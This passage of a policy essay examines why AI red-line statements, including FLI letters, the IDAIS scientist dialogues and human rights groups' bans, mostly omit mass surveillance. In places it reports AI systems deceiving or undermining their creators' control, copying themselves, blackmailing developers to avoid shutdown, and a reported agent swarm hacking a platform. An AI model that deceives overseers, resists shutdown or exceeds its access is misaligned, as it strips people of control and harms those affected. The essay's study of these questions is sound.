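The appeal bases its boundaries on dignity, community, rights and accountability. Its drafters also complained that AI is already concentrating power in a few hands, which is closer to the lock-in argument. But they did not suggest that surveillance could make anyone's power permanent, so the clause belongs with the rights argument.

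The drafter behind the LeggeZero newsletter also did not explain the part of the appeal on mass surveillance. The newsletter asked readers to imagine the principles as law and gave four examples: no legal personhood for AI, limits on its use by armies and courts, an international treaty with an inspection body, and a right to live without AI. The last has some bearing on surveillance, since the drafter describes it as freedom from having to "suffer AI systems against your will", and people can hardly opt out of a camera network. However, the newsletter illustrates this right with examples of dealing with a human being at a public office, a school or a hospital.

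### The Statement on Superintelligence

FLI released its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, less than six weeks after the Rome appeal. A signatory's post, *The perpetual technological cage*, reproduces the text. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would be lifted only with strong public support and a "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable. Because it would end once both conditions were met, it is strictly speaking a conditional moratorium rather than a red line.

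The demand follows a paragraph of context that lists concerns about economic obsolescence and disempowerment, "losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity, and control", national security risks, and possible human extinction. The institute borrowed this format from the 2023 extinction statement, whose introduction described a "succinct statement below" that would create "common knowledge" of how many experts were worried. That introduction did not list any particular harms.

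The statement mentions the loss of civil liberties but does not name surveillance. Mass monitoring would violate civil liberties, but so would censorship, arbitrary detention or a ban on public meetings, so the phrase would not alert a reader new to the subject to AI surveillance. The statement also attributes these losses to the race to build superintelligence, although police forces and intelligence agencies can monitor whole populations with far weaker systems. It would not restrict those systems, and its first sentence welcomes "innovative AI tools" for the health and prosperity they may bring. It also omits replication and, unless "national security risks" covers it, weapons uplift.

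The prohibition might still obstruct lock-in another way, by denying a regime the most capable machines for preserving its founder's aims, but the institute did not give this as a reason. One signatory objected in Asia Times that a "privileged few" had made superintelligence a strategic goal. He or she was objecting to who decides whether to build it, and did not predict that their power would last forever.

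The October 2025 statement omits mass surveillance, although Tegmark had just helped to draft the Rome appeal, which has a clause on it. The two texts set almost the same conditions for superintelligence, and their words about scientific consensus are identical. The omission does not show that Tegmark thought surveillance unimportant, since a single-issue petition has good reason to stay short, but his organisation could make its main public case about AI without mentioning it.

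### What changed at the Future of Life Institute

The institute's two open letters both warn of economic displacement and loss of control, and both call for a halt to development. The 2025 letter adds concerns about freedom, civil liberties and dignity. The closest equivalent in the 2023 letter is its phrase about disruption to democracy.

The institute may have changed its vocabulary because it had come to see AI oppression as a catastrophe in its own right. It may also have wanted to appeal to a wider range of people, since someone who thinks talk of extinction is science fiction may still sign a petition that defends freedom.

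Much of the evidence from 2025 supports the second explanation. When the Future of Life Institute announced that almost 65,000 people had signed, it stressed that they "span many backgrounds and beliefs". Asia Business Daily's headline, *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*, shows how wide the range was. The difference from 2023 was one of degree, since the pause letter had already attracted signatories from outside computer science, including Elon Musk, the politician Andrew Yang and the economist Daron Acemoglu. But the most prominent signatories in 2023 came largely from universities, technology companies and AI organisations.

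In March 2026, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the institute endorsed, sought even broader support. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) counted 34 principles in the declaration and reported that Tegmark had helped coordinate the project. The declaration's endorsers include Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; the consumer advocate Ralph Nader; trade unions; and evangelical leaders.

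The declaration has separate principles on liberty and privacy, and another that bars companies from exploiting data about people's mental or emotional states. It also forbids AI designs that can self-replicate or control weapons of mass destruction, which is a different danger from helping a person build such weapons. A clause titled "Avoid Societal Lock-In" states that AI development must not "irreversibly limit our agency over our future". This counts as a lock-in concern if the standard is an explicit reference to permanence. But the declaration does not name surveillance, and the clause would apply equally to a society that had come to depend on its machines.

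This omission would be odd if the institute wanted only a broad coalition. Five days earlier, Tegmark had called a ban on domestic mass surveillance "overwhelmingly popular", so adding one should have lost the coalition little support. Some endorsers with a background in national security might have resisted an explicit ban, or the drafters may have thought their principles on liberty and privacy already covered mass surveillance.

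The best evidence for a change of view is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026). The US Department of War had told Anthropic to allow the military unrestricted use of its AI or lose a $200 million contract, and Anthropic had refused to let its systems control weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, Tegmark called domestic mass surveillance of Americans "a red line that should never be crossed" and asked lawmakers to write the prohibition into law. Nothing the institute published about its 2023 letter is as direct. Its newsletter, *DoW vs. Anthropic*, later called the company's red lines the "bare minimum".

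Tegmark's statement is limited as evidence for two reasons. He was responding to a dispute in which the company and the government had already made surveillance an issue, so he did not pick it from among all the dangers of AI. He also argued differently about surveillance and autonomous weapons. He called both "affronts to our dignity and liberty", but warned of catastrophe only from the weapons, which he said could escalate conflicts by accident and spread to hostile states and terrorists. He wanted autonomous weapons banned worldwide, while his red line on surveillance protected American citizens and he defended it only on grounds of liberty.

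By early 2026, the institute was willing to call mass surveillance a red line, which it had not done in 2023. Its chair, Tegmark, gave the same reason that human rights advocates had given for years. He called the surveillance "Orwellian" but did not repeat Orwell's warning that such a regime might never end, although a government's demand for the technology in February gave him an obvious opportunity to make that lock-in argument. The coalition explanation also fits the wording of the October statement better than a new theory of catastrophe does.

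## Statements by Chinese and Western scientists

Chinese and Western scientists agree on the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) at small meetings, whereas anyone could sign the Future of Life Institute's open letters. More than half of the 24 people who signed in Beijing in March 2024 belonged to Chinese universities, companies or institutes. The group met five times between October 2023 and April 2026. Its members asked governments to act on weapons, cyberattacks, deception and self-copying AI, but never asked for a limit on mass surveillance.

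### How the dialogues work

The computer scientists Bengio, Yao, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting. Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu and founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit, runs the series with local partners. For example, the University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted the London meeting, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

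Safe AI Forum's *Our mission* describes the organisers' aim as reducing catastrophic risks. That aim steers the meetings away from everyday harms such as biased hiring software, but it does not obviously exclude surveillance, because Ord and others count permanent tyranny as a catastrophe.

The scientists and governance specialists first discuss the risks among themselves and write a statement, which they then usually take to people with power. On the second day in Beijing, they met senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. That account comes from the organisers' side, and the officials did not commit to anything by expressing enthusiasm.

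The participants also presented their Shanghai statement to senior officials in July 2025. Around the same time, Hinton met a vice minister of science and technology and Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and a Politburo member. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out that the official accounts of those two meetings do not specify which AI dangers came up.

IDAIS is close to a Track II dialogue. Its participants include well-connected former officials such as Fu Ying, once a Chinese vice foreign minister, who signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. It is not strictly a US–China dialogue, since Canadians, Britons and Singaporeans also take part. A few signatories hold public posts, which makes IDAIS slightly like a Track 1.5 dialogue. Ong Chen Hui, an assistant chief executive at a Singapore government agency, signed in Venice, and IDAIS's *Bringing together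 senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists two staff members of a research academy under China's industry ministry among the Shanghai signatories.

### Terrorists and disempowered institutions

More than twenty scientists and governance experts attended the first meeting, held on 18–20 October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. According to Tsinghua AIR, the institute Zhang founded, only some of them signed the statement. The organisers released it on 31 October, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit.

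The Oxford statement, IDAIS (2023), first warns that malicious people could easily get around developers' safety filters and misuse advanced AI, and that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. It then warns that future systems might escape human control altogether, and adds that "even aligned AI systems could destabilize or disempower existing institutions".

An aligned system does what its designers intend, so the last of these warnings concerns the effects of AI that works properly. It is the closest any IDAIS statement comes to the worry about concentrated power, since it would cover a small group using obedient AI to push aside courts and parliaments. It fits the lock-in argument less well, because a government that uses AI surveillance to keep power is itself an existing institution, strengthened by AI. The signatories did not explain whom they feared, and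 they could equally have meant that economic upheaval would overwhelm governments.

The scientists called for more monitoring of AI and discussed no other kind of monitoring. They asked governments to monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and require developers to register their most capable models.

The Oxford signatories also called for red lines but did not list any. An AI system that crossed one would have to be shut down immediately, along with all its copies, and governments would cooperate to keep this possible. This remedy suits an AI system that misbehaves, but it makes little sense when a government uses AI to spy on its own citizens, because that government would have to order the shutdown.

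### Surveillance in a parallel paper

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues released in October 2023, did warn about surveillance. The journal Science published a revised version in May 2024 as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. At least eight of the paper's authors have signed one or more IDAIS statements: Bengio, Hinton, Yao, Russell, Zhang, the computer scientist Dawn Song, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Xue Lan, a governance specialist at Tsinghua.

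The 2023 version lists "pervasive surveillance" among the large-scale dangers of AI, next to automated warfare and mass manipulation. The authors thought these dangers especially serious "in the hands of a few powerful actors". They also warned that AI could "cement" global inequities, by which they meant entrenched inequality rather than an entrenched regime. The shorter passage in Science keeps "pervasive surveillance" but drops the reference to a few powerful actors.

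Neither version makes the lock-in argument. The authors wrote of an irreversible loss only when they discussed autonomous AI systems that escape human control. They gave surveillance two words, but explained in much more detail how such a system might copy itself across servers to avoid human intervention or, in an open conflict, use biological weapons. Their proposals include licences for powerful models, safety tests and monitoring of supercomputers, but no limit on how governments use AI to watch people.

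The paper shows that the scientists behind the IDAIS statements had thought of surveillance, because Yao, Zhang and Xue, all from Tsinghua, put their names to the phrase.

### A surveillance system under the Beijing red lines

The Oxford statement had no list of red lines, but five months later the Beijing signatories wrote one with five. None of the five would prohibit a security ministry from using an AI system that connects street cameras to facial recognition, reads private messages and ranks citizens by how likely they are to organise a protest, if the ministry's engineers understood the system and it did exactly what officials asked.

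The ban on replication and improvement applies to an AI system that copies or improves itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". A ministry could install a copy of an AI surveillance system in every province and upgrade every copy each year without breaking the ban, because its own staff would approve and carry out the work.

Surveillance is a way to gain power, but the IDAIS ban on power seeking covers only power gained by the AI system itself. Under the ban, no AI system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence", where "its" refers to the system. When a ministry uses the system to arrest its opponents, the ministry becomes more powerful, and the red line does not restrict ministries.

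The system itself might cross this line if it hid information from officials to make them dependent on it, or gained access to more databases without permission. The red line would then protect the ministry from its own software. The word "unduly" weakens the red line further, because for a state system the state would probably decide how much influence is undue.

The weapons line shows that the signatories were willing to restrict what people can do with AI as well as what AI does on its own. It forbids AI systems to "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or to violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. "Actors" are people and organisations, including governments, which the signatories did not exempt. Read literally, the line would stop American and Chinese laboratories from using AI to design much better nuclear warheads. It does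 not affect the surveillance system, which is not a weapon of mass destruction.

A government conducting mass surveillance would come closest to breaching the red lines if it used AI to hack its citizens' phones. The signatories wanted no AI system to be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". Spyware that copies messages costs its victims no money, and the signatories did not say whether a loss of privacy could be equivalent. The wording also would not cover attacks that a human operator approved individually. A government that controls its country's telephone networks could often read messages without hacking.

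The ban on deception covers only an AI system misleading its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other four red lines. A ministry could keep an entire surveillance programme secret from the public without breaching the ban.

The signatories' opening sentence refers to unsafe "development, deployment, or use", and the next mentions of risk include misuse. This weakens the possible defense that the list omits surveillance because its red lines are for AI development and surveillance is a matter of use. The signatories could have written a surveillance line in the same form as the weapons line, forbidding AI systems that substantially increase anyone's ability to monitor a whole population. That line would have been hard to apply, because any model that reads well would help with such monitoring. A rule addressed directly to governments would have been clearer.

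At least one Beijing signatory has argued for rules of that kind. Zeng, Guan and colleagues write that red lines against existential risk should constrain both advanced AI and the "AI actors" connected with it. The lead author, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements. His position would allow a red line on a government's use of AI, but it does not imply that he would support one on surveillance.

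Ord also signed in Beijing, although he took the risk of permanent tyranny seriously and the list did not address it. He told Silicon UK that there had been "remarkable agreement" at the meeting on "the red lines humanity must never cross". He may have valued agreement on five dangers more than a longer list that some of the others would not sign, so his signature does not necessarily mean that he had changed his mind about tyranny.

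### Venice and Shanghai

The signatories had promised to extend the list, but when they met in Venice in September 2024, they focused on enforcing the existing red lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), they proposed no new red lines, but referred to ones "such as" those from Beijing and called for more scientific agreement on where to draw others.

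The scientists explained how enforcement might work. Regulators would set early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model might be close to crossing a red line. Developers would need to do only limited testing below these thresholds, but above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the design is safe. Independent experts would audit the work, and monitoring would continue after release.

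The security ministry's supplier could meet all of these requirements. Its safety case would truthfully show that the system does not copy itself, deceive its makers or help anyone build weapons. The supplier would also submit the case to the authorities of its own country, which own the surveillance system. The signatories proposed that states check one another's claims about safety, and later perhaps about large training runs, but did not suggest checking how a government treats its citizens.

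The Venice statement mentions privacy once, where it calls for "privacy-preserving and secure" ways to verify what developers and states claim about their AI. Such methods would let inspectors confirm a test result without seeing confidential information. This would make it easier for rivals to accept inspection, but it would not protect citizens from surveillance.

Robinson, the former UN human rights commissioner, signed this statement but probably had little chance to bring human rights concerns into it. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* reports that the first day's discussions became the basis of the statement, and that Robinson and a group of policymakers joined the scientists on the second day.

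The comparison with nuclear weapons also shaped how the organisers presented these meetings. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in Noema, the magazine of the institute that co-hosted the Venice meeting, opened with the 1955 manifesto in which Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned of nuclear war. That precedent offers less guidance on a government's surveillance of its own people, because such surveillance threatens those people first, whereas nuclear war threatened both superpowers at once.

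The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025 and dealt mainly with AI systems that deceive people. Its signatories wrote that some systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They asked for proof of safety from developers, research into AI that is safe by design, and "Global Verifiable Red Lines" for actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards. Neither the organisers' summary nor Concordia AI's mentions surveillance.

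Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation whose chief executive signed the statement, calls the proposed limits "behavioral" red lines. They are narrower than the Beijing list, which also restricted the help that AI could give people in building weapons. The emphasis on verification also favours limits on how models behave over limits on how states use them. Researchers in several countries can run the same test of whether a model deceives its operators, but inspectors would need access to a state's police and intelligence services to verify that it is not monitoring its whole population.

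Several of the Shanghai signatories addressed surveillance elsewhere. Russell had contributed to the World Economic Forum list, Hendrycks had linked surveillance to lock-in, and Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Tegmark signed the Rome appeal seven weeks later. Their individual views cannot explain why the signatories did not ask for a limit on surveillance in Shanghai. The meeting's subject partly explains the omission, since a statement about deception has less reason to cover police cameras than a general list of red lines does.

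### Attacks by non-state actors

The fifth meeting, held in London on 17–19 April 2026, focused on the spread of AI tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons rather than on surveillance, which had been at the centre of Anthropic's public dispute with the US Department of War for about two months. The participants predicted that people with minimal resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and warned that biological misuse would follow soon after. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) reproduces their statement in English, with an official Chinese translation.

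The signatories said these capabilities used to be "concentrated in states" and were now reaching terrorist groups and individuals. They therefore took possession by states as given and treated the spread to others as the danger. In Beijing they had said that no AI system should give "actors" substantial help with weapons of mass destruction, and "actors" covered governments as well as terrorists. In London they instead asked governments, above all those of the United States and China, to cooperate against non-state actors.

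A footnote defines non-state actors differently in English and Chinese. The English text says they include individuals, criminal groups and "other non-governmental entities" that have the intent and capacity to misuse AI. The Chinese text defines them as groups or individuals without government authorisation, whose motives may include ideology and profit.

The difference matters for private companies that work for a state. The English definition could include a firm that hacks phones on a government's orders, because the firm is non-governmental, but the Chinese definition excludes it because it has government authorisation. An official who used a state system for personal ends could fall under the Chinese definition but not the English one. Neither definition covers a ministry that carries out its own government's surveillance policy.

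The London proposals would also require some monitoring. Developers would check the identity of people who want to use the models most capable of cyberattacks, watch for misuse, and work with law enforcement and bodies such as Interpol. The signatories asked for "appropriate safeguards for user privacy throughout". This monitoring is far more limited than Bostrom's freedom tags, but it involves a similar trade-off, because developers would have to monitor many innocent users to find a few attackers.

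The London signatories named no red lines. In three meetings over the two years after Beijing, the group did not add surveillance to its list. Because it was repeated, the omission is more significant than it was in March 2024, although the later meetings each had a narrower theme than the one in Beijing.

### The International AI Safety Reports

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence whose advisers come from about thirty countries. The report prohibits nothing, but its classification shows where a large group of experts thought surveillance belonged. The 2025 edition sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts biological and chemical weapons under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions.

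The 2025 edition has no separate category for surveillance. The closest is privacy, which it lists among the systemic risks, along with job losses, copyright and environmental damage. It deals mainly with AI systems that leak personal data and people who use AI to uncover private information about others. A state that monitors its population would do the latter on an enormous scale, but the edition does not make that connection.

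The 2026 edition, which has a narrower scope, keeps the three groups but omits the chapter on privacy. Its systemic risks are the effects of AI on jobs and on human autonomy, meaning people's ability to think and decide for themselves. Weapons and loss of control keep their own sections, and both editions give them more prominence than surveillance.

### A declaration outside the dialogues

Three weeks before the London meeting, two IDAIS participants, Russell and Yi Zeng, supported a declaration that did name mass surveillance. It came about after The Elders, a group of former political leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, brought together AI experts and Nobel laureates. The declaration, which The Elders also published in Chinese as *各国政府必须立即采取行动，为公共利益管理人工智能* (2026), calls on governments to manage AI in the public interest. The English version lists both participants among its supporters.

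The declaration's supporters warned that AI systems are already contributing to mass surveillance, discrimination and the erosion of civil liberties. They listed these harms under the rule of law and human rights. They warned of catastrophic consequences only under peace and security, where they placed biological, chemical and nuclear risks. They did not call for a ban on surveillance or suggest that it could make a regime permanent, so they were making the rights argument and treating surveillance only as a background harm.

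They also wrote that the scope of AI safety must widen to include social, political and economic effects, which goes well beyond anything Russell and Zeng had signed at IDAIS. Zeng, a scientist at a Chinese state academy, was willing to support a text that criticises mass surveillance, at least when the passage named no country. The subject was therefore not completely closed to Chinese participants, though one signature is little evidence of what the others would have accepted.

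### Other unofficial talks

No US–China Track II dialogue of 2023–2025 other than IDAIS is known to have published a joint list of red lines, though one may exist, because many of these talks leave little public trace. In July 2025, for example, Concordia AI co-hosted a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, two Tsinghua centres and two Oxford groups. It followed the Chatham House rule, which allows participants to repeat what they heard but not to reveal who said it.

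Individuals at these gatherings did propose red lines. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, raised them that month at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, in a conversation about US-China cooperation. Outside the dialogues, two Chinese organisations wrote a detailed list that same week. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had co-hosted the IDAIS meeting, and Concordia AI set out red lines and early-warning indicators for developers of general-purpose AI in a risk management framework. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, strategic deception, self-replication and collusion between systems. The framework therefore addresses AI that influences what people think, but not government use of AI to monitor their opinions.

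## Human rights organisations' red-line lists

In November 2021, more than two years before the scientists met in Beijing, the member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. It states that "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". The organisers of the Global Call later cited this sentence as a precedent. China was among the 193 states that adopted the Recommendation. The United States had left UNESCO in 2018 and rejoined in 2023.

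A UNESCO recommendation is not a treaty, and a government that ignores the sentence on surveillance faces no court case or penalty. Each member state must still submit the text to its own authorities within a year and later report on what it has done.

The Recommendation also leaves both terms undefined. Governments seldom describe their own programmes as mass surveillance, even when police cameras recognise every passing face or intelligence agencies collect internet traffic in bulk, although both practices monitor people who are under no suspicion. China could therefore accept the sentence even though its local governments had spent years buying facial recognition technology after episodes of unrest. Still, a Chinese scientist who wanted a red line on mass surveillance at the later dialogues could have pointed out that China had already agreed to one in principle.

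UNESCO's sentence on mass surveillance belongs to a passage on proportionality, which makes the rights argument by asking people who use AI to show that it is a suitable means to a legitimate aim and respects human rights. The preceding sentence asks that a human make the final determination in decisions that are irreversible, hard to reverse or a matter of life and death. The words "In particular" link the two sentences, so a reader might take mass surveillance as an example of irreversible harm. But the remedy for irreversible decisions is a human decision-maker, and a permanent tyranny could have those too. The text does not mention surveillance helping rulers stay in power.

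### What the EU banned

The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act would have banned a few practices under Article 5, including some live facial recognition by police. On 30 November, 114 civil society organisations asked for much more in a declaration, *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021). European Digital Rights, Access Now, the Panoptykon Foundation and seven other groups drafted it, and the signatories included Amnesty International and ARTICLE 19.

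The EU adopted the final Act in 2024, and the bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025. Those that concern surveillance and profiling fall well short of the declaration in most respects:

| Practice | What the 114 organisations wanted to ban | What Article 5 bans |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying people at a distance by face or other biometric traits | All use, by anyone, live or on recordings | Live use by police in public places, with exceptions |
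| Social scoring | Scoring by companies as well as public authorities | Scoring by anyone, if it leads to disproportionate treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated context |
| Sorting people by biometric data | Tracking or judging people in public spaces, and any sorting by sensitive traits | Deducing traits such as race, religion or political opinions, with an exception for some police work |
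| Emotion recognition | All use | Use in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Predicting crime | All predictions and risk profiles by police and courts | Predictions about a person that rest solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Profiling migrants | Profiling that restricts the right to seek asylum | Nothing specific to migration |
| Collecting faces for recognition databases | No specific demand | Untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security cameras |

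Police may still identify people in real time in public places to search for missing people or particular victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to try to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to look for suspects in certain serious crimes, such as murder, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country must first pass a law that permits this, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours.

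The ban does not cover recorded footage. The 114 organisations thought that searching it could be just as harmful, since police could identify protesters after the protest was over. But the Act's rules for high-risk systems require a link to a crime, the threat of one, or a particular missing person. Police could therefore search footage of a peaceful march for a suspect, but could not lawfully identify the whole crowd without such a link.

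Neither Article 5 nor the 114 organisations used the phrase "mass surveillance". They named technologies and the people who should not be allowed to use them, which gives a police chief a much clearer idea of what is forbidden than UNESCO's sentence does. The EU's lawmakers and the organisations both objected to what surveillance does to people now. In the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, the lawmakers wrote that live recognition can make a large part of the population feel constantly watched and discourage people from assembling, and that scraping faces adds to "the feeling of mass surveillance". The 114 organisations wrote that AI worsens "structural imbalances of power" and does most harm to marginalised people.

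ARTICLE 19 says that the European Parliament voted in June 2023 to ban several uses of biometric systems for mass surveillance in public, and that later negotiations with governments weakened those bans. It presents the EU's AI Act as a case where even a mature, well-coordinated campaign failed to secure red lines. That assessment is fair for facial recognition, where the exceptions cover much of what police would want to do, but harsh on the social scoring ban, which lawmakers extended to private companies as campaigners had asked.

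### Surveillance for national security

The EU AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even when a private contractor runs them. An intelligence agency could therefore identify everyone on a country's streets in real time without breaching Article 5, although the country's constitution or the European Convention on Human Rights might still forbid it. The exemption matters especially for the lock-in argument, because a ruler looking for disloyal officials would probably turn to the security services.

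Amnesty International's *Recommendations to the Parliamentary Assembly and Committee of Ministers* (11 April 2024) opposed a similar exemption in an AI treaty being drafted by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states. It also listed red lines, calling for the treaty to ban public facial recognition, social scoring, predictive policing, biometric categorisation, emotion recognition, and profiling tools that violate the rights of migrants and refugees. The draft would only have required each country to assess whether it needed a ban or a moratorium.

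Amnesty International had also called for a ban on remote biometric technologies that lead to "mass and discriminatory surveillance". The ban would stop companies from developing, selling and exporting them, and police from using them. The EU's law is narrower because, as Amnesty noted, it does not apply to systems that European companies develop for export. A manufacturer could therefore supply a foreign security ministry with equipment that police at home could not lawfully use.

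Amnesty's demand on national security was less absolute. It asked the drafters to replace the blanket exemption with exceptions that states would assess case by case. Each would need a legal basis and a legitimate aim, and would have to be necessary and proportionate. If a government justified one of the practices on Amnesty's list under such an exception, the ban on it would no longer be a red line in the strict sense.

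Amnesty International called the growth of counter-terrorism powers in Europe "Orwellian", as Tegmark did surveillance in the United States. Like him, it objected to the loss of freedoms, including privacy, free expression and freedom of movement, and did not argue that the powers could never be taken back.

The Council of Europe adopted the treaty in May 2024 without Amnesty's list of bans. States do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that they will still respect international law. Each state decides whether any use of AI needs a ban.

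### When to ask for a ban

In September 2024 ARTICLE 19 advised campaigners on when to call for a red line and when to oppose a technology by other means, such as lawsuits, complaints to regulators or pressure on companies. It found that campaigners do not necessarily have to choose, since a campaign to ban biometric tools is likely to benefit if others are challenging the same tools in court. A legal victory, a moratorium or a company's decision to stop selling a product can also make a ban politically possible.

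Campaigners who want a ban might sometimes do better to wait before asking for one. A campaign for a ban can lead to a permissive law that encourages the technology and makes it look legitimate, and some American cities have reversed their bans. ARTICLE 19 therefore advises campaigners to look for possible "blowback" before they choose an opportunity, and to settle which technologies, users and places a ban should cover. The wording of a ban also matters, because a law that forbids a city to buy facial recognition may still let it accept the software as a gift, and in some jurisdictions gifts escape public scrutiny.

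This advice makes omissions by human rights groups harder to interpret. A group that asks only for a moratorium or more transparency may be waiting for a better moment to demand a ban.

In July 2026, as governments were about to meet in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Global Partners Digital asked them in *Drawing the Line* (2026) to commit to red lines and pay for the monitoring needed to enforce them. It asked the meeting's chairs to include red lines in the official outcome, and it wanted companies to build the limits into their products from the start.

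Global Partners argued that none of this was radical, because human rights law already requires states to restrict practices that they cannot show to be lawful, necessary and proportionate. The argument makes red lines easier for governments to accept, since they would not be taking on new obligations. But a red line forbids a practice even when its justification is strong enough to pass a proportionality test. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy, but accepted that states may run such programmes with adequate safeguards. An absolute ban on mass surveillance would therefore go further than the court did.

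### Weapons and replication in the rights lists

The lists from human rights organisations omit two of the Beijing scientists' red lines: AI that helps people build biological or chemical weapons, and AI that copies itself. The UNESCO Recommendation, the 2021 declaration, the call by Global Partners Digital and Amnesty's list of red lines prohibit neither. On national defence, Amnesty asked for bans on autonomous weapons rather than on AI that helps people build weapons. It wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control, and any that use sensors to target people, with or without human control.

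The date explains much of the omission in the earliest texts. UNESCO and the 114 organisations published theirs a year before ChatGPT, when few non-specialists were discussing what terrorists might learn from a chatbot. Treaties had also banned biological and chemical weapons decades earlier, so a rights group could reasonably leave them to arms control experts.

That excuse was weaker by July 2026. Global Partners asked a new UN scientific panel to prioritise evidence on high-risk AI capabilities, which could include both dangers. But it described the harms that worried it most, such as fabricated facts, deepfakes and manipulation, as "not a distant risk but a present reality".

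Global Partners' definition of a red line also tends to exclude weapons uplift. It covers only harms that are inherent in a system's purpose and that no safeguard can sufficiently reduce. A system for identifying everyone in a public square fits this definition because its purpose is to monitor people. A general-purpose chatbot that could help someone culture a pathogen fits less well, since its makers built it for other things and can try to filter out the dangerous answers.

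EU lawmakers made a similar division in the AI Act. The recitals list lower barriers to developing weapons, and models that copy themselves, among the possible risks of the most capable general-purpose models. The companies that make these models must assess and reduce such risks, whereas Article 5 prohibits certain kinds of surveillance outright.

None of the human rights lists bases its demand on the lock-in argument that surveillance could stop a regime from ever falling. UNESCO's sentence about irreversible decisions and ARTICLE 19's remark about authoritarian governance come closest. The argument would have given campaigners another reason for the bans they already wanted, but they had little need of it. A court can decide whether a camera network violates someone's privacy today much more easily than it can assess a prediction that the cameras will keep a government in power for centuries,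 and a campaigner who relied on that prediction might seem less credible about everything else.

### The UN rights chief and existential risk

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, had long supported the kind of bans the campaigners wanted. In November 2023, according to Amnesty International, he wrote to the EU institutions in favour of banning tools that predict individuals' crimes, infer people's emotions or scrape faces for recognition databases. He was still stressing present harms in February 2026, when he warned at a summit in India that AI could deepen inequality and amplify bias (Sharma 2026, *UN rights chief*). A report his office published in June focused on due diligence, the checks states and companies use to find and prevent rights violations, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*.

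On 7 September 2026, Türk went much further in a speech opening a session of the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva. In *HRC63* (2026), he agreed with people inside the industry who fear that advanced AI could be an "existential risk to humanity". He considered an AI too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. He called for "cast iron guarantees" of safety before it was too late. At a minimum, he said, the countries that host AI companies and those in the supply chain should agree on red lines, with independent verification.

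He did not say what the red lines should be. Both of his examples concerned loss of control, so he presumably meant limits on the behaviour of AI systems. He had been more specific earlier in the same speech, when he joined calls for an urgent ban on weapons that kill without human involvement.

Türk mentioned surveillance separately, in a passage on protest and free expression. He said that digital surveillance was becoming "an increasingly powerful tool of repression" in countries including Angola, Myanmar and Serbia, but he did not connect this to his call for red lines or suggest that surveillance might make the repression permanent. In the passage on AI, he criticised the owners of technology companies rather than governments that spy on their citizens. He complained that "a handful of men" had almost unlimited power over the technology and wanted the freedom to exploit people's data.

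What he meant by an existential risk is also uncertain. Citizen Digital's *AI could pose existential risk to humanity* reports that he did not elaborate, and that a spokesperson for his office mentioned failures that could disrupt critical infrastructure and democratic institutions. Those would be grave, but people could recover from most of them. The spokesperson also cited a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face. That incident may help explain why his language changed between June and September, but it was unrelated to states' use of AI to watch people.

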